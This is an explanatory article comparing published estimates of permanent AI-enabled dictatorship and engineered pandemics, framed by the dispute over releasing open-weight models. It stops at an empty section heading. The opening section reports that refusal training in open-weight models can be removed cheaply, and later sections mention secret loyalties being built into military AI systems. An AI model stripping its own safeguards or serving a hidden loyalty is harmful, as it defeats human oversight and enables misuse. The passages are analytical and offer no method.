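# Published probability estimates of permanent dystopia and of engineered pandemics

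## The two outcomes, and why open-weight release makes people compare them

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any event that permanently destroys most of humanity's future potential. Over roughly the past two decades, philosophers, economists, forecasters and survey researchers have tried to estimate the probabilities of particular existential catastrophes, and of smaller disasters that could grow into them. Some of these estimates are for unrecoverable dystopia, a very bad form of society from which humanity can never escape. The usual example is a world dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. Others are for engineered pandemics, which spread a pathogen that people have modified or made. Advanced AI has given people a practical reason to compare these estimates, because publishing a powerful model for anyone to use may make such a dictatorship less likely and an engineered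 pandemic more likely.

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and let customers send requests through an app or a programming interface, so they can screen requests, close accounts and patch faults. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and retrain it on new examples. Most such models are not strictly "open source", since developers usually keep the training data and code to themselves. Nobody can recall the weights once they are released. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), hosting sites can delete their copies, but a motivated user can still find or keep another.

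Users can also undo the training that makes an open-weight model refuse dangerous requests. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, said in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found this tampering "pretty trivial and low-cost", and that the open-weight models it tested were quite comparable to frontier ones. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities (cited in Simon Hedlin, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, 2026).

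### The dispute over release

The argument that open-weight release guards against tyranny starts from the fact that rulers and tycoons have always needed other people to carry out their plans, and those people could refuse. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. A small group with sole control of very capable AI could do without such a workforce and its consent. The group would lose this advantage if everybody else had comparable AI, and no government or company can take back published weights. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, regards preventing mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review article that cites her. 80,000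 Hours also favours sharing the best capabilities widely "whenever this is safe".

The case against release depends on that condition. A model that helps people make a pandemic pathogen causes harm if it reaches even one person who wants to use it for that, and no developer can withdraw it after release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a version of this argument in July 2026. He worries that sufficiently capable models may let attackers quickly weaponise pandemic-level viruses with widely available materials, while defence takes years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up the development and distribution of Covid-19 vaccines.

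Both arguments rest on the lack of central control over a released model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says this lack of control both decentralises power and makes risk difficult to manage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives no general verdict on open release. It says some models might enable acute misuse if developers release the weights, others might concentrate large amounts of power if developers keep them closed, and some might pose major risks either way.

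The public debate over open-weight models in summer 2026 was only partly about dictatorship and pandemics. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had come close to the performance of the leading American systems, and its release set off an industry campaign in defence of open weights, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Microsoft published the companies' open letter as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories argue that competition keeps the gains of AI from ending up "concentrated in a few hands", which is a claim about markets, and they never mention dictatorship. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from a libertarian think tank, is closer to the concern about dictatorship,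 since it presents open models as a safeguard against government interference with people's access to information and services.

Amodei did not sign, though he also opposes a ban. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The danger he ranks first is that an authoritarian government builds the most powerful AI and uses it for permanent military superiority or very deep repression, and he ranks misuse by attackers second. The two camps therefore don't divide neatly into people who fear dictatorship and people who fear pandemics. Amodei denies that open weights affect the first danger, because the worst model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and secret police. All sides have a financial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and the signatories include firms that sell chips, hosting and open models.

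People who accept both dangers can still disagree about how far open-weight release spreads power, which depends on whether people can use the models they download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, lists the diffusion of power among the benefits of openness. It also notes that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, and concludes that misuse at the frontier is mostly a risk from well-resourced attackers. By the same reasoning, ordinary citizens would gain less from those models than the word "open" suggests. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

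The other disagreement is over whether attackers or defenders gain more. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case for each side. Anthropic discovered that people had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it could ban them, which the developer of a downloaded model could not have done. But when AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, its staff used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on closed ones treated their work as an attack. The Hugging Face case is weak evidence about vaccines, because it concerns computer security, where a defender can patch a system quickly. Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway, because an attacker must still obtain materials, build and test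 the agent, weaponise it and release it.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, extends the fear of attackers to technology in general. It sets out the hypothesis that, at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless states acquire far greater powers of preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. He leaves open whether the urn contains one. Oversight strong enough to stop every such attacker would also be very useful to a dictator who wanted to rule forever, so a remedy for one outcome could help to bring about the other.

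### Degrees of dystopia

People who estimate the chance of "dictatorship" may mean anything from a decade of it in one country to the end of political freedom everywhere.

Democratic backsliding is the mildest of these. An elected government weakens the courts, the press or the electoral system without abolishing them, and voters can still reverse the damage. Backsliding has ended in dictatorship, but 80,000 Hours calls this rare.

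A coup in one country goes further, since a small group seizes the state outright, and in an AI-enabled coup the group relies on advanced AI to do so. 80,000 Hours describes several routes: a head of state might command military systems that engineers have trained to obey him and not the law, a developer might build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later deploys, or an attacker might hack many military systems at once. Mature democracies almost never suffer coups today, so an estimate of the chance of a coup in one is mostly a guess about how much AI would change that.

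Most regimes that begin this way eventually end because the dictator dies, generals turn on him, workers strike, or foreign rivals outgrow the regime. Stable totalitarianism is a totalitarian regime that lasts for a very long time, such as a thousand years or more. Stead and Hobbs describe how AI could prevent the usual endings. Loyal AI systems could replace the officials whose support a ruler needs, automation could make strikers' labour unnecessary, a self-reinforcing lead in AI could keep rivals permanently behind, and systems with a ruler's values could keep enforcing them after his death. Such a result is a form of lock-in, in which a state of affairs, such as one group's rule, becomes practically impossible to change.

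The most extreme case is a permanent world regime, with no foreign enemies to fear and nowhere for its subjects to flee. Even a successful coup in the most powerful country would fall well short of this, 80,000 Hours points out, because no single institution today makes all the important decisions. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three conditions: AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire the power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. These conditions don't specify how badly the rulers treat everyone else. 80,000 Hours allows that a benevolent ruler or great material abundance might make such a future tolerable, though it does not find this very convincing. A person's probability for extreme concentration of power should therefore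 be somewhat higher than their probability for a dystopia that arises from it.

### Degrees of pandemic

Pandemic severity is usually measured by the number of deaths. Some researchers ask about an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Forecasting tournaments have asked about a "catastrophe" in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, which would now mean more than 800 million deaths. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is slightly higher, at the death of 15% of the world's population or an economic collapse of comparable gravity. Covid-19 killed many times more than 100,000 people but nowhere near 10% of humanity. Extinction would be harder still to cause, since a pathogen would have to reach people on islands, in submarines and in remote villages, or leave too few survivors for humanity to continue.

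A survey question about human-caused epidemics should get higher probability estimates than one about engineered pandemics, even if both specify the same death toll, because it covers more causes. A human-caused epidemic is any epidemic that people start, by accident or on purpose, including one that begins when an unmodified virus escapes from a laboratory. An engineered pandemic needs a pathogen that people have modified or made.

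Every pandemic that causes extinction also kills at least 10% of humanity, and every one that kills 10% also kills at least 100,000 people, so a consistent forecaster cannot give a higher death toll a higher probability than a lower one. The degrees of dystopia are not ordered as strictly, because a world regime might arise through conquest or economic dominance without any coup at home. A forecaster can consistently give 5% to a coup in one country and 0.1% to a permanent world regime (invented figures). But a reader who takes that 5% as the chance of permanent dystopia, and compares it with someone else's 1% for a pandemic that ends humanity, is comparing a disaster that a country may recover from with one that nobody survives.

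### How people arrive at the numbers

The published figures come from four kinds of exercise. One is personal judgement, in which an author weighs everything they know and states a number. The author can consider things that no model captures, but readers cannot check the weighing, so they have to decide how much to trust the author.

A chain estimate makes more of the reasoning visible. The estimator lists steps that must all occur, guesses the probability of each given that the earlier ones have occurred, and multiplies. Steps of 50%, 40% and 10% give 2%. This has the real advantage that critics can dispute a particular step, but errors multiply too. If each of five guesses is 1.5 times the correct value, the product is more than seven times the correct value. The estimate can just as easily be too low, if the event can also happen by a route outside the chain.

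In a forecasting tournament, organisers put identically worded questions with fixed end dates to many people, often let them argue and revise their answers, and usually report the median. Some participants are superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. That record is the best evidence of skill available under any of the four methods, but it is weaker than it looks. People can do well on questions that resolve within a year or two by knowing base rates and current affairs, and nobody yet has a score for questions about the end of the century.

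Expert surveys carry weight because the respondents know the subject. Researchers send a questionnaire to people with standing in a field, such as those who publish at its main conferences, and summarise the replies. Respondents may spend a minute on a question that tournament forecasters debate for weeks, and those who reply may be more or less worried than those who don't. Small changes in wording can also change the answers a lot.

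Any of these methods can produce a conditional estimate, the probability of an event given that some other stated event occurs. It cannot stand in for the plain probability of the event unless the condition is nearly certain. Some writers think the whole practice is misleading. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (p(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe), two sceptics urge readers to examine the actual pathways to disaster, and the assumptions and mathematics behind figures that only seem precise. That is good advice for a chain estimate, but a personal judgement may have no mathematics to examine.

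### From one year to many

Some estimates give the risk per year and others the risk over a century, so a reader needs a way to convert. Let p be the probability that the event happens in any one year. The probability that it does not happen in that year is 1 − p, and the probability that it fails to happen for T years in a row is (1 − p)^T. The probability that it happens at least once in T years is therefore

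1 − (1 − p)^T

If a river has a 1% chance of flooding a certain house each year, the chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. Adding the yearly chances would give 30%, which is too high because it counts 30-year periods with two floods twice. A probability P over T years converts to a yearly probability of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

The formula assumes that p is the same every year and that a year without the event doesn't change the probability for the next. River floods roughly fit this assumption, at least while the climate and the banks stay the same. A danger that depends on fast-changing technology may not, in which case the forecaster needs a separate probability for each year and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T).

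## Toby Ord's table and the risk lists before it

Between 2008 and 2020, researchers linked to Oxford University published three general lists of threats to humanity and gave probabilities for most of them. All three lists include a probability for engineered pandemics or for the technology that would make them possible, but none includes a separate one for dystopia. In a fourth publication, on biological risk alone, researchers tried to derive the pandemic probability from data, and their highest estimate is thousands of times their lowest.

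### How the early lists left dystopia out

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that Bostrom directed, held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks. The organisers gave an informal questionnaire to the participants, mainly academics who worked on such risks. For each of various dangers, participants gave their best guesses at the probability that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, and everyone before 2100.

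*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported median estimates of the chance that the single biggest engineered pandemic before 2100 would kill at least a million people (30%), at least a billion (10%) or everyone (2%). For the single biggest natural pandemic, the medians were 60%, 5% and 0.05%. So the respondents thought a natural pandemic more likely to kill a million people, but an engineered one 40 times more likely to kill everyone. The median for extinction from any cause was 19%. If the danger stays constant, a 2% risk over the 92 years to 2100 is about 0.022% a year, or 1 in 4,600.

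These medians may be too high, for several reasons. People who attend a conference on catastrophes probably worry about them more than other academics. Sandberg and Bostrom left blank answers out of the medians, though they acknowledge that some blanks may have meant zero. They also warn of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a category a higher probability once someone has listed its parts. They don't report how many people answered.

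The questionnaire had no row for dictatorship. Several respondents wrote "totalitarian world government" in the space for other risks, but nobody estimated its probability. A row would have fitted badly because all three columns were defined by deaths, and a regime can oppress billions of people forever without killing many of them. The 19% refers only to extinction, so it also leaves out permanent dictatorship. In EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, a short item about the conference, Bostrom ranks despotism high among potential catastrophes, alongside biological weapons and pandemic disease.

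In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Twelve risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), Dennis Pamlin of the foundation and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute did give bad government its own entry. They wanted two probabilities for every risk, in nearly all cases over the next hundred years. One was for an "infinite impact", meaning the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering from which it never recovers. The other was for an "infinite threshold", a smaller disaster that could start a chain of events ending in an infinite impact. For pandemics, this threshold is a pandemic that could kill two billion people or more.

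For synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological systems, they give 1% for the threshold and 0.01% for the infinite impact. They estimate natural pandemics separately, at 5% and 0.0001%. They say the two pandemic figures differ so much mainly because disease leaves infrastructure and ecosystems intact, so the survivors could rebuild. By these figures, a natural pandemic that crosses the threshold has a 1 in 50,000 chance of leading to the infinite impact, compared with 1 in 100 for a synthetic biology disaster that crosses it.

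Pamlin and Armstrong based these numbers on estimates other people had published, which ranged from careful calculations about asteroids to what they call "guesstimates" about AI. The estimates for synthetic biology mostly concerned its use in war, and depended on assumptions about how a pathogen would have to differ from existing ones to cause an infinite impact. Pamlin and Armstrong consider synthetic biology the most uncertain of the twelve risks, and note that most of the information about it comes from synthetic biologists, who may not be impartial.

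The report gives no probability for "future bad global governance". Its executive summary, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, divides governance disasters into failures to solve solvable problems, such as extreme poverty, and active steps that make things worse, such as building a global totalitarian state. According to the summary, the probability of these disasters is hard to estimate, and nobody can impartially rank totalitarianism against billions of deaths. The main report adds that there is very little relevant data.

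Later readers have turned this into the stronger claim that the risk "cannot be quantified". The phrase comes from a review by Beard and colleagues, as quoted by Michael Aird (2020), who compiled a public spreadsheet of existential-risk estimates. Pamlin and Armstrong were collecting existing estimates, so a blank may only mean that they found none they could use. However, the economist Bryan Caplan had published in 2008 a 5% estimate for a lasting world totalitarian government, in a book that Bostrom co-edited.

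Even with better data, Pamlin and Armstrong's definitions would have left out some permanent dystopias. They define a collapse of civilisation as a drastic fall in both population and political, economic and social complexity. A world dictatorship could keep a large population and an elaborate bureaucracy indefinitely, so it would count as an infinite impact only if it later caused a collapse. This omission matters for policy because Pamlin and Armstrong suggest that mass surveillance may be necessary to stop dangerous projects in synthetic biology. Surveillance would also help a dictator, and anyone weighing the two effects would find an estimate for the risk from synthetic biology but none for the risk of dictatorship.

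### Three ways to derive a pandemic figure

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) examines whether it is worth spending money to prevent human extinction from biological weapons. This required a probability of extinction, which they could not calculate from past frequency because no biological attack has come near to causing it. They used three rough models and recommend treating the results as initial guesses.

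Model 1 uses the 2008 survey. The paper lists as a strength that the organisers asked directly about extinction, and as weaknesses that the answers were subjective and the respondents had no training in giving calibrated probabilities. The model's range is 0.05% to 2% a century. The low end is the survey's median for a natural pandemic, so only the 2% is relevant to weapons.

Model 2 begins with laboratory research that makes dangerous viruses more transmissible or more lethal. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated in 2015 that accidents in such research in the United States have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a global pandemic. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie double the figure. They assume that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, which multiplies it by four. Finally, they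 assume that 1 in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would end in extinction or permanent collapse:

0.002% to 0.1% × 2 × 4 = 0.016% to 0.8% a year

0.016% to 0.8% × 1/10,000 = 0.0000016% to 0.00008% a year

The model's result is low almost entirely because of its final factor, 1 in 10,000. At the upper end, the model gives a 0.8% yearly chance of a global pandemic from research, or about 55% over a century. The paper acknowledges that 1 in 10,000 is "somewhat arbitrary" and calls it excessively conservative. Using 1 in 100 instead would make the result a hundred times higher with the same laboratory data.

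Model 3 uses the sizes of past attacks and wars. Earlier researchers had found that casualties in both roughly follow a power law, which means that the chance of an event exceeding x casualties falls in proportion to x raised to some fixed negative power. For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons the power is about −0.5, so an attack with ten times the casualties is about three times rarer. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extend this curve to attacks that kill more than five billion people. They assume one attack a year, and a 10% chance that a disaster of that size eventually leads to extinction:

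(5,000,000,000)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

0.000014 × 1 × 10% = 0.00014% a year

For war the exponent is −0.41, which gives a chance of about 0.0001 that a war kills more than five billion people. The estimate assumes one new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths, and again a 10% chance that extinction eventually follows. The resulting chance of extinction is 0.00005% a year.

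This extrapolation goes far beyond the data. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents the paper records between 1972 and 2014, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone, and they killed five people. The formula gives a probability of 1 that an attack causes at least one casualty, but the assumed rate of one attack a year comes from counts that include hoaxes and threats. The paper's example of an attack with over 1,000 casualties is the one by Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, and nearly all of those casualties survived. Both problems push the estimate up. Another limitation pushes it down, because a curve fitted to the past can't include weapons that nobody has been able to build yet.

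| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's method | What it starts from | Existential risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Guesses at the 2008 conference | 0.05% to 2% |
| Model 2 | Pandemics from laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Model 3 | Casualties in past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest. The survey's 2% is more than 140 times even the top of Model 3's range. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think all their estimates could still be wrong by many orders of magnitude. They concede that the two calculated models leave out the main source of future risk, which is technology that would let far more people build advanced biological weapons. The debate over open-weight release is about that possibility, so neither model is much help in it.

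The paper's argument needs very little precision, so it can accommodate such a wide range. It considers spending $250 billion over a century to cut the risk of extinction by 1%. If everyone who might live in the next 1.6 million years counts equally, this is at least 100 times more cost-effective than ordinary biosecurity, even on the lowest estimate. But if policymakers discount future lives at 5% a year, the result depends on the model. With the survey's figures, saving a year of life costs between $1,300 and $52,000, which compares well with health care in rich countries. With the other two models, it costs between $190,000 and $16 million, and the money would do more good in hospitals.

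Copying errors have added to the confusion. Aird lists an annual risk of 0.0000016% to 0.008% under "global pandemic" and suspects that it covers only natural pandemics. The range comes from Model 2, which is about pathogens from laboratories, and only the lower number is annual; the upper one is the risk for a century. His separate entry of 0.00019% a year for biowarfare and bioterrorism correctly adds Model 3's two results. He also gives Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for synthetic biology as 0.0001%, but their report has 0.01%. Aird does mark the sources he hadn't properly read, including these two, and advises people to check the originals.

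### Ord's table

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the same Oxford institute, published the best-known list in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He estimates the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He counts unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction, so his is the first of these lists that clearly covers a permanent dictatorship in which billions of people remain alive.

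| Source of the catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total, including smaller natural risks | 1 in 6 |

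"Anthropogenic" means caused by people, and "unaligned" AI is, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, about 3.3%, is more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones. It is also a little above the 2% from the 2008 survey, but the survey covered only extinction and a slightly shorter period.

Ord's estimates are personal judgements, and he asks readers not to treat them as objective or precise. He means them to give the right order of magnitude, and says each could easily be three times too high or too low. For engineered pandemics, that gives a range of about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. A factor of three is a small margin, given that Millett and Snyder-Beattie, working on the same question three years earlier, could not narrow the figure to within a factor of 10,000. But Ord may mean only that a threefold error wouldn't surprise him, which would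 leave room for larger ones.

In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, which Aird quotes at length, Ord splits his estimate for AI into a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future. He splits his estimate for nuclear war into a 5% chance of a full-scale war and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. These splits let a critic dispute either part of an estimate. Aird's collection has no equivalent for engineered pandemics, and the biological heading on his sheet of conditional estimates is empty. Readers therefore got the 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics as a single number, although the book discusses the evidence behind it.

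### What the 1 in 50 can mean

Ord lists dystopian scenarios under "other anthropogenic risks", along with nanotechnology, contamination by microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. He gives only a combined estimate for all five.

Quoting 1 in 50 as Ord's probability of dystopia therefore overstates it. The figure is an upper limit on the dystopian scenarios he placed in this line, and the table gives no lower limit. If the five dangers together come to 2%, at least one must have a probability of 0.4% or more, but that one could be nanotechnology. A reader might guess that dystopia accounts for half of the line, or 1 in 100, but the table neither supports nor contradicts that guess.

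The risk of dystopia from all causes could also exceed 1 in 50, because some of it may belong under AI. Ord concentrates on an AI system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentions that the builders of such a system might be trying to win wars or maximise profits, and that people might deliberately misuse extremely powerful AI. He doesn't make clear whether his 1 in 10 includes those cases. If a ruler used obedient AI to suppress all opposition for ever, the AI would be aligned in the sense that it did what its owner wanted, and a human would still be in charge, but humanity as a whole would have lost its future. This could count as "unaligned AI" on a broad reading, or as "other anthropogenic risks" on a narrow one. It is also the form of dictatorship that matters most to the dispute over open weights.

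The table therefore can't be used to rank permanent dictatorship against engineered pandemics, because Ord's numbers allow either to be more likely. Comparing only the 1 in 30 for pandemics with the 1 in 50 that includes dystopia leaves out any dystopia risk counted under AI. If only a third of the 1 in 10 for AI stood for people using AI to impose a permanent tyranny, dystopia would match pandemics before any contribution from the 1 in 50. If none of it did, and nanotechnology made up most of the 1 in 50, pandemics would be many times more likely than dystopia.

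### The dispute over 1 in 30

In a critical review of *The Precipice* in 2020, James Fodor put the risk from engineered pandemics over the same hundred years at 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000, nearly 17,000 times lower than Ord's estimate. He warned that his estimates "should not be taken very seriously", since in his view nobody has enough information to make sensible ones, and said he gave them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. According to Aird, Will Bradshaw criticised some of Fodor's inputs in the comments. Fodor's disagreement with Ord was much smaller on unaligned AI, where his estimate was 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's 10%.

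Part of the gap arises because Fodor estimated only extinction, while Ord also included permanent collapse and dystopia. A pandemic that left survivors in scattered, declining groups could count for Ord but not for Fodor. This difference could explain a factor of 17,000 only if nearly all existential catastrophes from pandemics left people alive. Ord could hold that view, but his figure would then depend on the claim that the survivors could never recover. Pamlin and Armstrong thought recovery very likely after a natural pandemic, because buildings, machines and farmland would survive it.

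More of the disagreement is about how likely a terrible pandemic is to end humanity, and the earlier estimates can be compared on this alone. In the 2008 survey, the median for extinction from an engineered pandemic is a fifth of the median for a billion deaths, though dividing one median by another gives only a rough idea of what the respondents thought. Pamlin and Armstrong's figures for synthetic biology imply 1 in 100 once their threshold is reached. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume 1 in 10 once five billion people have died, and 1 in 10,000 for any global pandemic that comes out of a laboratory. A pandemic that has already killed five billion should be more likely to end humanity than one that has killed a million, but nobody has measured any of these fractions.

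Sceptics have good reasons to make the fraction tiny. A pathogen would have to reach the remotest populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and spread faster than detection, treatment and other countermeasures could contain it. Pathogens also often face an evolutionary trade-off between deadliness and spread, because one that kills its host quickly has less time to infect others. Pamlin and Armstrong expect people in isolated places to survive even the most perfectly engineered pathogen, and think extinction unlikely unless society fragments so badly that it succumbs to a later danger.

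Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept most of this for natural disease but argue that a designer doesn't face the same limits. Each of the worst properties already exists in some disease. Untreated rabies kills almost everyone who develops it, and the 1918 influenza reached virtually every human community. No known disease combines these properties, but researchers modifying mousepox produced a strain that killed all the infected animals and overcame the vaccine. Disease has also caused near-total losses before. Diseases that Europeans brought to North America killed 98% of the Western Abenaki, and disease probably helped to exterminate a species of rat on Christmas Island. Both are imperfect precedents, because several diseases struck the Abenaki at once, without vaccines or modern medicine, and the rats lived on one small island, while humans are spread over the whole planet.

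Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause extinction, and the Soviet Union developed agents that were more virulent and harder to treat. Millett and Snyder-Beattie know of no state that has tried to make a weapon capable of ending humanity, and say that non-state groups have so far lacked the ability. Accepting a figure near Ord's therefore requires believing that this will change within the century, either because states develop such weapons as a deterrent or because the skills spread to people like the members of Aum. Fodor's figure is easier to defend if the future resembles the past. Forecasters in a later tournament gave median estimates for extinction by 2100 that fell between Fodor's figure and Ord's.

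## The odds of a permanent world dictatorship: Caplan and 80,000 Hours

Caplan's 5% is the best-known estimate for permanent world dictatorship, which the general lists left out. His chapter "The totalitarian threat" in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) gives this as the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. In 2024 Stephen Clare made a separate calculation for 80,000 Hours that first came to about 1 in 30,000. He and his colleagues changed it to about 1 in 330 after readers responded. Caplan and Clare estimate the probability of different events over different periods, and they also disagree about how such a regime would come to power.

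### Why Caplan thinks totalitarianism could last

Caplan distinguishes totalitarian regimes from ordinary authoritarian ones. A totalitarian government tries to change human nature, which requires an all-embracing ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, and control of the media, the armed forces and the economy. Such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The main ones didn't last long, and Caplan asks whether that was inevitable or lucky.

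Caplan thinks it was mostly luck that totalitarianism did not last in Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and China. The Nazis fell only because foreign armies defeated them. Hitler's own generals had wanted a less aggressive policy, and a more cautious Hitler would probably have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, and their successors then relaxed the system. Khrushchev killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised farming. Caplan thinks they did this because they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because communism had failed economically, as is commonly believed. Stalin and Mao were most secure while they were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

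They lost faith largely because they could see richer and freer countries. A regime can shield its future leaders by cutting off contact with the outside world, as North Korea has done, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas and its rivals outgrow it. So a totalitarian state with free neighbours has to risk either its leaders' loyalty or its strength. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so it would face neither risk. Caplan thinks a world of a few totalitarian empires, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the regimes of the last century.

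Caplan thinks technology matters mainly because it could solve the problem of succession. He expects better surveillance of ordinary citizens to add little, since the Soviet state after Stalin kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He sees the threat to the regime as secret sceptics who rise through the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might expose them, and drugs might make everyone more docile. He thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if doctors could have kept them in peak condition forever.

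The history supports the claim that these regimes could have lasted longer, but it doesn't show how much longer. Caplan admits that there are very few cases, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one. North Korea fits his account fairly well. The Kim family had ruled for 76 years by 2024 and had twice passed power from father to son. But he expected isolation to work only for a few generations, and nobody has observed a totalitarian state without an outside world.

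### What the 5% covers

Caplan offers the number as a guess. He gives it because economists like to ask one another "What's your p?", and because a person who calls two risks "serious" hasn't said which one he thinks is the greater threat. He also says how the number would change under four conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None: his overall estimate | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
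| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents stay free to decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan's estimate changes by a factor of about three depending on who controls genetic screening, and by a factor of 250 depending on whether countries merge. His 0.1% estimate for a world where the number of independent countries does not fall is nearly true by definition, because it is hard to see how a world government could arise without reducing that number. His estimate of a 25% chance of a thousand-year tyranny if all countries merged is more informative.

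These figures also limit how likely he can think a merger is. Let w be the probability that the number of countries falls to one. That case alone contributes 25% × w to the overall estimate, so

25% × w ≤ 5%, and therefore w ≤ 20%

Yet elsewhere in the chapter Caplan says that over a few centuries world government "seems likely to gradually emerge". If "likely" means more than 50%, his overall estimate should be above 12.5%, more than twice the 5% he gives. He might answer that the 25% wouldn't apply to a world government that left separate countries in existence, much as the European Union does. But a loose federation like that is hard to place in his table.

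Caplan also thinks a world government will begin democratically or not at all, with countries handing over powers step by step, perhaps starting with a global environmental agency. He expects tyranny to come later, when there is no free country left to compare it with. In a 2006 paper, Bostrom had suggested that a country could instead use a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI to subjugate everyone else. Caplan found this highly implausible because modern communications would stop the leader from keeping its monopoly for long enough.

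So the 5% probably includes very little for dictatorship through AI, the kind relevant to the dispute over open weights. Caplan's reply to Bostrom has held up reasonably well so far, if the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. It would fail if a lead of a few months were decisive, for example because the leader's AI was speeding up its own research, or if followers had the models but not the computing power to run them at scale.

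The definition excludes a permanent authoritarian regime that didn't try to remake its subjects, although Caplan notes that authoritarian governments have been much more durable than totalitarian ones. It also excludes Orwell's three empires, because none of them governs the world. But the 5% includes a regime that falls after a thousand years and leaves humanity free to recover. Ord would call that a dark age, not an existential catastrophe, as long as humanity's prospects afterwards were as good as before.

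80,000 Hours blurred this difference in a short profile that preceded Clare's. That version of *Risks of stable totalitarianism* described Caplan's 5% as a risk of "perpetual totalitarianism". It called the real risk "much lower", because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes wouldn't be truly perpetual, but gave no estimate of its own. Caplan's 5% only required a regime to last a thousand years, so some of this disagreement was about the definition.

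Caplan's estimate also depends on how people respond to other dangers. In a 2008 post on Econlib, an economics site, he repeated the 5% and warned that a world government created to prevent other disasters could itself become totalitarian, which he considers the greater danger. If fear of engineered pandemics persuaded countries to merge, his probability would rise from 5% towards 25%. The risks of a pandemic and of a world dictatorship are therefore not independent.

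### How AI could make a dictatorship last

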